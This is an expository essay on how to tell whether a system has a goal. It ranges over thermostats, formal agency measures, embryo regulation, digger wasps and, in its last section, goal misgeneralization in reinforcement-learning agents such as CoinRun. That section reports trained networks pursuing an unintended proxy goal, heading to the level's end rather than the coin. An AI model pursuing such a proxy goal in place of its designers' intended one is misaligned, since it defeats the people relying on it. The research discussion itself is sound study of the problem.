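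With the air conditioner, the first description still correctly predicts that the thermostat will close the circuit in a cold room, but the second wrongly predicts that it will stop doing so. Adding a false belief that closing the circuit warms the room can repair the second description, but only if no amount of evidence can change that belief. The description with a goal is then longer than the first and predicts nothing more.

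Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* is a goal plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. The observer gives each category a prior probability of one half, calculates how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and applies Bayes' rule:

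P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depended on its last move and whatever was in front of it, which gives 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device description fit much better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent description. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36, because hardly any simple rule would have led it there.

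The method has only two categories. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, neither description predicted its movement well, but the calculation still gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues also point out that if every computer program is allowed as a device, one of those programs is a planner that accepts any goal, so the agent description can never outscore the device description by more than the length of the planner. To address this, they suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run.

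Kenton and colleagues also object that a controller with only one yes-or-no decision already has a very short description, so attributing a goal to it cannot shorten that description much. They add that the method uses only what a system actually did, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

### Scoring a controller in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues keep Dennett's idea but replace the two categories with a continuous score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. They start from Kenton and colleagues' procedure but criticise it for never defining what makes something a mechanism. If a researcher describes the mouse's world without labelling the mechanisms, the procedure no longer finds an agent.

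To calculate the new score, a researcher first chooses which variable is the system's decision and what the system might be trying to achieve. The next step is to build a family of predictors, one for each level of skill, which are otherwise as random as possible so that they assume nothing else about the system. For a single decision, a predictor gives each option d the probability

π(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(d′))

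U(d) is how well option d serves the supposed goal on average, and the sum covers all the options. When β is zero, the predictor guesses at random, and when β is large, it nearly always expects the best option. The score is the average of

log₂ π(d) − log₂ (1/n)

for the predictor that does best, where d is the option the system took and n is the number of options. It measures how much better we can predict the system by assuming the goal than by guessing uniformly.

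Suppose a thermostat has two options, on and off, and faulty wiring makes it pick the wrong one 5 per cent of the time. Both kinds of mistake are equally common and equally costly. The best predictor gives the right option a probability of 0.95, and its average log probability is

0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ −0.29

A uniform guess gives each option a probability of one half, so its average is −1. The thermostat therefore scores about 0.71 bits per decision. A perfect thermostat would score 1 bit and a random one zero. MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms they use). The predictor's confidence has to match the system's skill. A predictor that gave the right option a probability of 0.99 would be overconfident, and the faulty thermostat's score would fall to 0.65.

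The score can never exceed log₂ n for each decision. A clock that can only carry on ticking has one option, and log₂ 1 is zero, so assuming a goal gains nothing. But this depends on which options the modeller allows. Suppose that once a day a clock may either carry on or jump forward five minutes, and that the supposed goal is showing the right time. The scores, in bits per decision, are these:

| What the modeller allows | Wound clock | Clock set by radio |
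|---|---|---|
| One option, carrying on | 0 | 0 |
| Two options, clock always right beforehand | 1 | 1 |
| Two options, clock equally often right or five minutes slow beforehand | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, both clocks always carry on, which is the right choice. In the third, the wound clock carries on even when it is slow, so it picks the right option only half the time, as a random clock would. The score separates the two clocks only if the modeller allows both the extra option and the varied starts. Likewise, the marble scores 1 bit if the modeller counts "push outwards" as something the slope could have done, and 0 bits if the slope has only one option. The orthogonality condition was about whether a response could have been different, and here the modeller has to decide that before calculating anything.

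The choice of goals matters as much as the choice of options. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version for cases where the researcher doesn't know the goal and searches for the one that predicts best. If the search covers every possible ranking of readings, the score of the wound clock in the third row rises from zero to one bit, because carrying on is always the best choice if the goal is to be as slow as possible. Any system with fixed responses can likewise get the highest score if the target is its own actions, so they advise leaving actions out of the target.

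If a system's setting changes, the target variables must include that setting, or the score will be too low. Suppose somebody keeps moving a thermostat's lever between 18 and 22 °C, and we record the thermostat's choices only when the room is at 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heater on half the time, and no fixed ranking of temperatures predicts when. If we instead define the goal as matching the room's temperature to the lever, every choice is predictable and the score is 1 bit.

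MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. With one goal square, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 over a run, and with two it scored 21.4. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it, which is why the robustness criterion requires a small target set. When they searched for the goal instead of specifying it, the scores were much closer, at 34.3 and 32.1. The agent headed for the nearest goal square, so it seemed to have a narrower goal than the one they had given it.

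The score is zero if a system's decisions cannot affect the supposed goal, so a thermometer scores zero for keeping a room warm, however closely it follows the temperature. But a system that always picks the worst option scores as highly as one that always picks the best. A thermostat wired to the air conditioner by mistake turns it on when the room is too cold and off when the room is too warm, so it still scores the full 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that makes the score negative for any system that does worse than chance, in which the miswired thermostat scores −1. Neither version requires the thermostat to adapt, so a correctly wired one gets the highest score in both but fails Kenton and colleagues' test, which does require it.

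The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system, as the second and third rows of the table show. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a system's internal workings might avoid this problem, which is more serious for trained networks than for thermostats. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes that a system is goal-directed in its mechanism if we can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The thermostat does surprisingly well by this standard, because the position of the lever is separate from the switch and the heater. A wound clock has no part that we could treat as a goal.

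### Does the answer depend on the description?

All these methods require the observer to choose something first. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is unavoidable. They define an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments a *reference frame*.

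We could draw the boundary around the thermostat alone or include the heater, much as Samengo's observer could include the demon or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model contains, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, which we could describe as having that goal. Whether a thermostat adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat that turns the heater on when the room cools changes its output while following the same rule.

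Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If they mean that one answer is as good as another, their argument doesn't show it. A train passenger is stationary relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and neither speed is arbitrary. Similarly, the thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test, while the thermostat with its designers passes. These results are about two different systems, and an experiment could reveal a mistake about either one.

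The broken thermostat is a harder case because two observers seem to disagree about one system. Suppose somebody moves the lever to 23 °C. A working thermostat brings the room to 23 °C, but the broken one leaves it at 20 °C. Only an observer whose description includes the lever can tell the two thermostats apart. An observer who leaves out the lever has done a less informative test, which is no reason to doubt the other observer's result.

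Even when the verdict depends on the frame, predictive success can favour one frame over another. In one of Orseau and colleagues' trials, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned and went to the green one. If agents could have only one goal, the device description predicted its moves better than the agent description. If agents could occasionally change goals, the agent description predicted them far better than either the device description or the single-goal agent description.

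The comparison with the train fails in one respect, because physicists have a formula for converting a speed measured from the track into one measured from the train, but nobody has a formula for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues say that they don't precisely define a frame or formally prove their claim. Some of their supporting claims are also narrower than their conclusion. For example, they say that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of an action. There could still be systems for which every plausible frame gives the same answer.

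Whether observers attribute a goal to a system therefore depends on how they describe it. This is arbitrary only if they can choose the description after seeing what the system does, as with the wound clock whose goal was to be as slow as possible. They can avoid this by stating the boundary, the options, the supposed goal and the range of situations before the test. Even then, two observers can agree on every prediction about a correctly wired thermostat and still disagree about whether it has a goal, because the descriptions with and without one are about equally simple, and which is simpler may depend on the language they use. They would have to reverse the heater to settle the disagreement.

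## An embryo that develops normally after being cut

Someone chooses a thermostat's set point by moving a lever. An embryo also reaches its usual result despite much interference, but nobody built it or chose that result. In the 1890s, one biologist began to suspect that no machine could do what an embryo does.

### Half a frog and a whole sea urchin

A fertilised egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight. The German anatomist Wilhelm Roux believed that each early cell could make only its own part of the body, like a tile in a mosaic. *Experimental Embryology* (1909) gives his reasons. Half-formed animals sometimes occur naturally, and damage to part of an egg led to a defect in the matching part of the embryo. Also, in 80 per cent of the small number of eggs Roux checked, the first division ran along the line that later separated left from right.

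If the first two cells are the future left and right sides, killing one should leave half an embryo. Roux tested this on frog eggs and published the work in 1888, as Kearl describes in *Contributions to the Development of the Embryo*. Roux first pricked one of the two cells with a fine needle, but the eggs either failed to develop or developed normally. He then heated the needle and held it in the cell for longer. Most of the eggs died and a very few developed normally, but in a small percentage only the undamaged cell survived, and it formed half an embryo.

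Hans Driesch agreed with Roux and set out in 1891 to confirm his result with sea urchins, whose first two cells come apart when shaken. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little sea water and shook them hard for five minutes. Each batch yielded only about ten separate cells. He eventually collected about 50, of which 30 survived the first few divisions.

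At first each cell divided as if its partner were still attached, producing the pattern of half an embryo. Driesch went to bed expecting half-larvae, but the next day he found whole ones, smaller than normal. If he had stopped watching that evening, he would have thought he had confirmed Roux's theory.

Driesch saw two possible explanations for the difference. Frogs and sea urchins might develop differently, or the dead cell that Roux left in place might have stopped the living one from forming a whole animal. In 1910 Jesse Francis McClendon completely separated the first two cells of frog embryos, and they formed whole embryos, which supports the second explanation. The frog cell apparently responds to having a neighbour, whether or not the neighbour is alive, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature of its coil rather than that of the room. But the species may matter too, because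 when a later experimenter used Roux's method on sea urchins, the surviving cell did not behave as Roux's frog cell had.

Roux replied that an injured cell has a predetermined back-up plan for making a whole animal. One such plan would explain the separated cells. But Driesch then squashed embryos between glass plates, so that their cells ended up with the wrong neighbours, and joined two embryos together. He still got normal larvae, including giant ones from the joined embryos. If each of these cases needed its own plan, the embryo would be like the robot with a table entry for every layout of the doors.

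### Driesch's case against machines

Driesch concluded that what an early cell becomes depends on its position in the embryo, and that any cell could become almost any part. In *The Science and Philosophy of the Organism* (1908), he argued that no machine could work like this.

Imagine an embryo as a row of 90 cells, and suppose that any piece of at least 30 neighbouring cells can form a complete animal. There are 1,891 such pieces. If a machine inside the row builds the animal, every piece must contain the complete machine. But the pieces overlap, so the 45th cell would have to be the left-hand end of the machine in some pieces, the right-hand end in others and somewhere in the middle in many more. Driesch thought that no arrangement of physical parts could keep its form when divided in so many ways. He inferred that something non-mechanical guided development, and called it *entelechy*,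 a term from Aristotle. The belief that living things depend on such a factor is called *vitalism*.

The argument fails because Driesch took every machine to be like a clock, whose parts are different and each do a fixed job, so that half a clock doesn't tell the time. Machines that regulate themselves were already common when he wrote, but they would not have changed his mind, since half a steam-engine governor doesn't work either. He overlooked machines made of many copies of the same part, each adjusting to its neighbours. A piece of such a machine can contain everything the whole contained. The cells of an early embryo are like this, because each has a full set of genes. Driesch showed that an embryo isn't built like a clock, but it can still work entirely through the interaction of its parts.

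### How cells can restore proportions

In the 1960s the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked how a row of cells could form the pattern of a French flag, one third blue, one third white and one third red, whatever its length. One solution is a chemical signal that spreads from cell to cell. Suppose the cell at the left-hand end keeps the signal at a level of 1, and the cell at the right-hand end removes it, keeping the level at 0. In a row of length L, the level at a distance x from the left settles at

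c(x) = 1 − x/L

Every cell turns blue if the level is above 2/3, red if it is below 1/3, and white otherwise. The boundaries therefore lie at L/3 and 2L/3, so if L halves, the width of each stripe halves too.

Signalling doesn't always have this effect. If the signal comes from the left-hand end and breaks down as it spreads, its level is roughly e^(−x/λ), where λ depends on how fast it spreads and breaks down. The length of the row isn't in this formula, so the boundaries stay at fixed distances from the source. If somebody cuts a row of 90 cells in half, the numbers of blue, white and red cells are these:

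| What decides a cell's colour | Whole row | Left half alone | Right half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fate fixed in advance, as in a mosaic | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 15, 0 | 0, 15, 30 |
| A signal that fades with distance from the left end | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 15, 0 | 0, 0, 45 |
| A signal held at 1 at the left end and 0 at the right | 30, 30, 30 | 15, 15, 15 | 15, 15, 15 |

The last row of the table applies if a cell at a cut edge takes over the job of the missing end. To do this, the cell needs to detect on which side it has lost a neighbour. It doesn't need to detect how long the row of cells is, so the same few rules work for all 1,891 pieces.

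Real sea urchin embryos recover from some cuts but not others. The first two divisions run from the top of the egg to the bottom, so each of the first four cells contains material from every level. The third division separates top from bottom. When the Swedish embryologist Sven Hörstadius cut embryos along that line, the lower half could form a fairly complete larva, but the upper half usually became a hollow ball. If he added a few small cells from the bottom of another embryo, the upper half could form a larva too. These small cells send signals to the cells around them. Whether a cut embryo is still in its basin of attraction therefore depends on the direction of the cut as well as on how much is left.

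Some of this signalling is feedback in the strict sense. In frog embryos, cells on the future back side produce a protein called ADMP, and make more of it when they receive too little of a related group of signals, the BMPs. ADMP acts much like the BMPs, so the extra ADMP makes up part of the shortfall.

### Open and closed systems

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy gave a more general answer to Driesch. He borrowed Driesch's word *equifinality*, which means reaching the same final state from different starts and by different routes. In *General System Theory* (1968), he argued that equifinality is normal in an open system, which exchanges matter with its surroundings. ("Open" here has nothing to do with open-loop control.) In a closed system, he said, the final state depends on the initial conditions.

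Suppose a sealed flask contains two chemicals that turn into each other at equal rates. If it starts with 100 grams of the first, it ends with 50 grams of each. If it starts with 60 grams, it ends with 30 grams of each. By contrast, a bath with the tap running and the plug out is open. If the tap adds 10 litres a minute and a tenth of the water drains away each minute, the volume, V, follows the equation

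dV/dt = 10 − V/10

and settles at 100 litres. An empty bath reaches 95 litres after half an hour, and a bath that starts with 200 litres falls to 105. An embryo also takes in materials and gives off waste, so von Bertalanffy saw no need for entelechy to explain why it reaches the same form from different starts.

But being open isn't enough to produce equifinality. If a pump removes exactly 10 litres a minute while the tap adds 10, water still flows through the bath, but the volume stays wherever it started, like the error on a wound clock. The first bath settles at 100 litres because the outflow increases with the volume. Some differences in starting state can also disappear in a closed system. The flask ends with 50 grams of each chemical however the original 100 grams were divided between them.

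Equifinality therefore shows that Driesch's inference fails, but it doesn't show that the embryo has a goal. The bath with the plug out settles at 100 litres without a float valve or any other sensor, much as the marble settles at the bottom of the bowl.

### Tadpoles with displaced faces

Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, studied a much more complicated pattern, the face of the African clawed frog. They interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which altered the embryos' voltage, acidity and gene activity. The tadpoles developed many different facial defects. One had a misplaced and pointed right eye, a jaw deformed on the right and an almost flat gill arch. By about five months, its eye was rounder and level with the other, its jaw had the normal U shape and its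 gill arch had curved.

Vandenberg and colleagues tracked the positions and shapes of these features over time and found that misshapen jaws and gill arches became more normal in the first months, before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. Not every defect disappeared. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, disturbed embryos in four other ways and scored the cartilage of the face at an early and a later tadpole stage:

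| Treatment | Early stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | More than 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| A molecule that hinders cartilage formation | About 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | At least 90% severely malformed | At least 90% severely malformed |

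No more than a tenth of the untreated tadpoles had malformed cartilage at any stage. In the thioridazine group, the nostrils began more than 10 degrees out of line on average and ended less than 3 degrees out. Tadpoles in the last group often lacked some cartilage altogether, which did not appear later. Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles at this age can reshape a part but cannot make a missing one.

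The missing cartilage doesn't account for every failure. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. Early on, the two drugs displaced one cartilage of the lower face by similar amounts. By the later stage, its angle was normal in the thioridazine group but had moved further from normal in the ivermectin group. Another cartilage, in the lower jaw, got worse in every tadpole treated with ivermectin. Eyes that had been normal in this group became misshapen.

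The angle of that first cartilage was the same in both groups, yet they changed in opposite directions. Whether a face recovers must therefore depend on more than this angle. Jones and colleagues found different patterns of nerves in the two groups and suggest that nerves may help to control the reshaping. They also found that genes for enzymes that break down tissue were slightly more active in the group that recovered. Neither finding shows what starts the reshaping or what stops it once the face is normal.

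### Do tissues have targets?

Michael Levin, one of the 2012 experimenters, interprets such results as goal-seeking by tissues. In his view, the cells of a face work together to reduce the difference between its present shape and a target shape, and stop when the difference is small. He often cites James's idea of reaching a fixed end by varying means as a definition of intelligence. He applies it to groups of cells because they reach a normal face by routes that no normal tadpole takes.

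Levin's best evidence for a stored target comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If researchers briefly disrupt the electrical connections between a piece's cells, it may grow a head at each end. If they later cut off both heads in plain water, the middle grows two heads again, although its genes are unchanged. He compares this to changing the setting on a thermostat.

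A critic can reply that regulation is enough to explain these cases. In the row of cells, each cell responds to the level of a signal, and no cell compares the flag with a picture of a flag. A flatworm with two stable electrical patterns could stay in either one as a light switch stays on or off, and the switch doesn't contain a picture of the lit room. The tadpoles also recover less thoroughly than we might expect if the whole face had a single target. Pinet and colleagues describe a tadpole with two malformed eyes, only one of which improved drastically. That looks more like each part adjusting to its immediate surroundings, although one tadpole isn't enough evidence to be sure.

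Levin can answer that thermostats also do nothing more than regulate, and that talk of targets led his colleagues to look for a setting they could change. This is a good reason to use the idea in a laboratory. The case for believing in stored targets would be stronger if researchers could use the electrical pattern to predict the shape of a face they had never seen, and then change the pattern to get a different face.

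Even if we accept that there is a goal, it is hard to say whose it is. The two cells of each of Driesch's sea urchin embryos would have made one larva together, but after he shook them apart they made two. If each cell already had the goal of making a whole larva, both cells fail in every normal embryo. If the goal belonged to the embryo, five minutes of shaking turned one owner of a goal into two, and joining two embryos does the reverse. The second answer is less strange if a goal belongs to whichever cells are exchanging signals. Unlike Samengo's observer of the demon, the observer would then have a reason to draw the boundary in one place.

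### Selection and self-maintenance

The tadpoles raise another problem for the robustness criterion. If ivermectin reliably produces a narrow jaw from a wide range of starting points, the criterion implies that the treated tadpole has a narrow jaw as its goal. But a biologist would say its development had gone wrong. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that the possibility of going wrong is central to goal-directedness. In their main example, blood platelets start a clot when they meet a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Because platelets respond to this marker rather than to the injury itself, they can form a clot at the wrong time and block an artery. Calling that clot a mistake requires a standard other than what the platelets actually do.

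Some philosophers look for this standard in the past. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that a system does something for the sake of a goal if the behaviour tends to bring about the goal and occurs because it has that tendency. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan defined a trait's proper function as whatever its ancestors did that explains why the trait was reproduced. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why there are still hearts. A tadpole's jaw should be wide enough for feeding because its ancestors' jaws were, and the ivermectin tadpole fails that standard.

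No ancestor of these tadpoles was exposed to thioridazine, so a supporter of this view has to say that selection favoured correcting faces in general, perhaps after injuries or cold weather, or accept that the recovery is a lucky by-product. The view also implies that a sea urchin embryo formed by chance, atom for atom like a real one, would have no goal, although it would recover from shaking just as well. Millikan accepts this kind of result, but someone who thinks that goals explain what a system does now will find it hard to accept, because the missing history makes no difference to what the copy does.

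Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead look for the standard in how an organism works at present. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and veins need blood to keep going, and the heart in turn needs them. An organism has to keep rebuilding the parts that keep it alive, so it can fail by its own standard. For behaviour to be goal-directed, they also require the system to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust it when something interferes, and then recognise success, persist or give up in a coherent way, whereas a marble adjusts in a sense but never gives up.

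*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) defends a similar view and rejects the robustness criterion as a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all stay in a stable state or return to it, but for different reasons. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system goal-directed if it tends to maintain the organisation its survival depends on. By this standard, the chance copy of an embryo has the same goals as the original.

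The view applies less clearly to a face. A tadpole that can't feed will die, so a working jaw counts as a goal. But if a tadpole with one slightly misplaced eye survives well, self-maintenance gives no reason to call the normal position a goal, even though the eye moves there. Some animals also behave in ways that shorten their own lives. Hill and colleagues mention self-sacrifice and suggest that its goal may be the colony's survival, which again raises the question of whose goal it is.

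Hill and colleagues also warn against defining goal-directedness by what explains it. Some birds inherit their songs and others learn them, so a definition that required a genetic programme would exclude learned songs before anyone had studied them. A definition that requires a history of selection is open to the same objection.

### A torpedo with somebody else's target

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought a target-seeking torpedo had a purpose of its own. Suppose designers build one to sink enemy ships by steering towards propeller noise. A crew fires it at a ship, but their own submarine is louder, so the torpedo turns round and heads for them.

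Under the robustness criterion, the torpedo's goal is the loudest propeller nearby, and it is heading there, so nothing has gone wrong. On Wright's view, the torpedo is making a mistake. Its guidance system exists because the designers chose it for its tendency to hit enemy ships, and he counts deliberate choice as a kind of selection. Millikan reaches much the same conclusion by deriving an artefact's function from its maker's intentions. Someone who accepts only natural selection would have to say the torpedo has no goal, since no torpedo descends from earlier torpedoes that reproduced.

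On the self-maintenance view, the torpedo has no goal of its own even when it works perfectly, because it does nothing to preserve itself and a direct hit destroys it. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that the purpose of an ordinary artefact comes from its user or designer, so the only goal here is the crew's, and the crew has failed to achieve it. They don't rule out that some machines could have goals of their own, and a torpedo that found its own fuel and rebuilt its worn parts would be a harder case.

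Someone who thinks a torpedo has a goal can point out that a courier has one too, although somebody else chose the address. An opponent can reply that the courier has something at stake, such as wages, and can refuse the job. But this shows that the courier has other goals besides delivering the parcel. It doesn't show that a system needs other goals in order to have the one somebody else chose for it.

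## A wasp and a game-playing network whose targets are moved

The robustness criterion requires a system to succeed despite perturbations, but it doesn't specify which ones, and an observer who leaves out the wrong one can get the goal wrong. If the submarine that fired the torpedo had been quieter than the ships it attacked, its crew would never have learned that the torpedo steers towards the loudest propeller. The torpedo would have seemed to hunt enemy ships. The most obvious perturbation is to move the thing the system seems to be after, and experimenters have often done this.

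### The wasp at her burrow

Some digger wasps feed their young on crickets. A female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, then comes out and pulls it in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again, as if to check the burrow a second time. In *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963), the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thinks of pulling the cricket straight in. He compared her behaviour to a set of subroutines in a computer. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", from the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for behaviour that looks intelligent but is merely mechanical.

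Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went down alone every time. The other wasps he tested in her colony were just as persistent. But in a second colony, a wasp went down alone only two or three times before she seized her cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in another place, the wasps went down alone every time. Fabre, who rejected evolution and thought that instinct could not cope with artificial conditions, treated the second colony as the exception.

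Later experimenters got equally mixed results:

| Experimenter | Wasps | What they did when somebody kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, about 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Took it straight in within eight moves on each of three days |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Repeated the visit up to 20 times, then took it in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated the visit three or four times at most |
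| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 wasps of the Peckhams' species | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 took it straight in, 5 gave up looking, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge probably took the story from a 1931 book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which gives the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. He left out that result and Fabre's name, and his readers in computing and philosophy had little reason to check. Keijzer suggests that the story also survived because people with opposing views of the mind can use it. Those who think the mind is not material can use it to set insects apart from humans, while those who think humans are machines can use it to argue that we are only more complicated wasps.

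The visit may be useful, since some wasps use it to turn round so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought the routine was useful because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Caterpillars also slide away on sandy slopes without an experimenter moving them. Teschner watched a wasp on one such slope lose her caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and held it with her legs while she turned. Her behaviour fits James's idea of a fixed end with varying means.

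Even Fabre's forty repeats are weaker evidence that the wasp is mechanical than the retellings suggest. If someone scooped water out of a bath forty times, a float valve would refill it forty times, and we would count that as robustness. The wasp looks mechanical only because we can see a shortcut that she doesn't take, but it may not be a shortcut for her if she needs to turn round inside, or if a parasite could have got in since her last visit.

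The same species can look rigid or flexible depending on what the experimenter changes. The wasps that Baerends tricked up to 20 times look after several nests at once, and they visit each one without prey before deciding how much food it needs. He gave them plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasps adjusted how many they brought, and one inspection could affect their deliveries until the next day. Moving the caterpillar at the entrance would not have revealed this flexibility.

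### A coin at the end of the level

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Experimenters choose everything it learns from, whereas nobody can control what a wasp or her ancestors experienced. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this control to give the first experimental demonstrations of a problem that AI researchers had discussed mostly in theory.

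Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching it earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. A training program adjusted a network's numbers so that the network scored more over time. The program used 100,000 computer-generated levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few routes. In every level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

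After training, the network was good at reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places in the levels. The network still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. This differs from a failure of skill, in which the network dies or gets stuck.

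A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), gives rates for a similar test. The network got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels. A player that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The network did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence that it was trying to get the coin.

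Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. This gave the network only a tiny incentive to seek the coin. If a player that only moves right misses about 44.5 per cent of randomly placed coins, it misses fewer than one coin in a hundred over the whole of training, and its average score falls from 10 to about 9.91. For a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level. Their network then went for coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one.

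Such a small variation isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Nobody can tell in advance how much variation a given game will need.

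### Two goals that fit the same record

The network had succeeded from a huge number of starts, so the coin passed the robustness criterion as its goal. So did the right-hand end of the level. The table shows why the training levels could not separate the two:

| Level | A player that wants the coin | A player that wants the right-hand end | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
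| Full of pits, coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Full of enemies, coin at the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Coin on a ledge halfway along | Climbs to the ledge | Passes below and goes to the end | Passes below and goes to the end |

More generally, let g(s) be the set of things a competent system with goal g might do from start s, and let b(s) be what the tested system actually does. Two goals, g₁ and g₂, both fit the tests if b(s) belongs to both g₁(s) and g₂(s) for every start tested. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. A test can rule out one goal and leave the other only if it uses a start where g₁(s) and g₂(s) differ.

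Bayes' rule shows how little the other tests contribute. After n levels, the odds on the coin against the right-hand end are

prior odds × [P(b₁ | coin) / P(b₁ | end)] × … × [P(bₙ | coin) / P(bₙ | end)]

where bᵢ is what the network did in level i. In the training levels, both goals predict the same behaviour, so each ratio is 1, and 100,000 successes leave the odds exactly where they started. Now suppose that a player that wants the coin gets a moved coin 95 per cent of the time, and one that only heads right gets it 55.5 per cent of the time. If the network misses a moved coin, the ratio is 0.05/0.445, which favours the right-hand end by about nine to one. If it gets the coin, the ratio favours the coin by only about 1.7 to one, because the coin may simply have been on the way.

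Moving the coin also fails to distinguish between some possible goals. A player whose goal is to touch the end wall does the same in all four rows as one whose goal is to keep moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these two goals by making the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it was not heading for the wall.

The system also has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was highest when the player was just in front of the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no noticeable difference to it. The two parts had therefore learned to favour different things, neither of which was the coin.

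No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative goal. If a network is tested only on Tuesdays and always goes for the coin, it might still go for the wall at weekends. We normally ignore such goals because they are complicated, but what seems simple to us may not be what a network learns most easily. Getting the coin is the obvious point of the game to a human player, but Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier for the network to learn.

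Sometimes the training doesn't determine which goal is right. In another maze, the reward during training was always a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the network a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things.

The coin experiment therefore doesn't refute the robustness criterion. When the coin is moved, the network still reliably heads for the right-hand end of the level, so reaching that end correctly counts as its goal under the criterion. But the experimenter can use the criterion to identify this goal only by varying the coin's position independently of the end of the level. Varying the pits and enemies shows how skilled the network is, but reveals little about what it uses the skill for. An observer of the wound clock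 would make a similar mistake by varying the pendulum's swing but never moving the hands.

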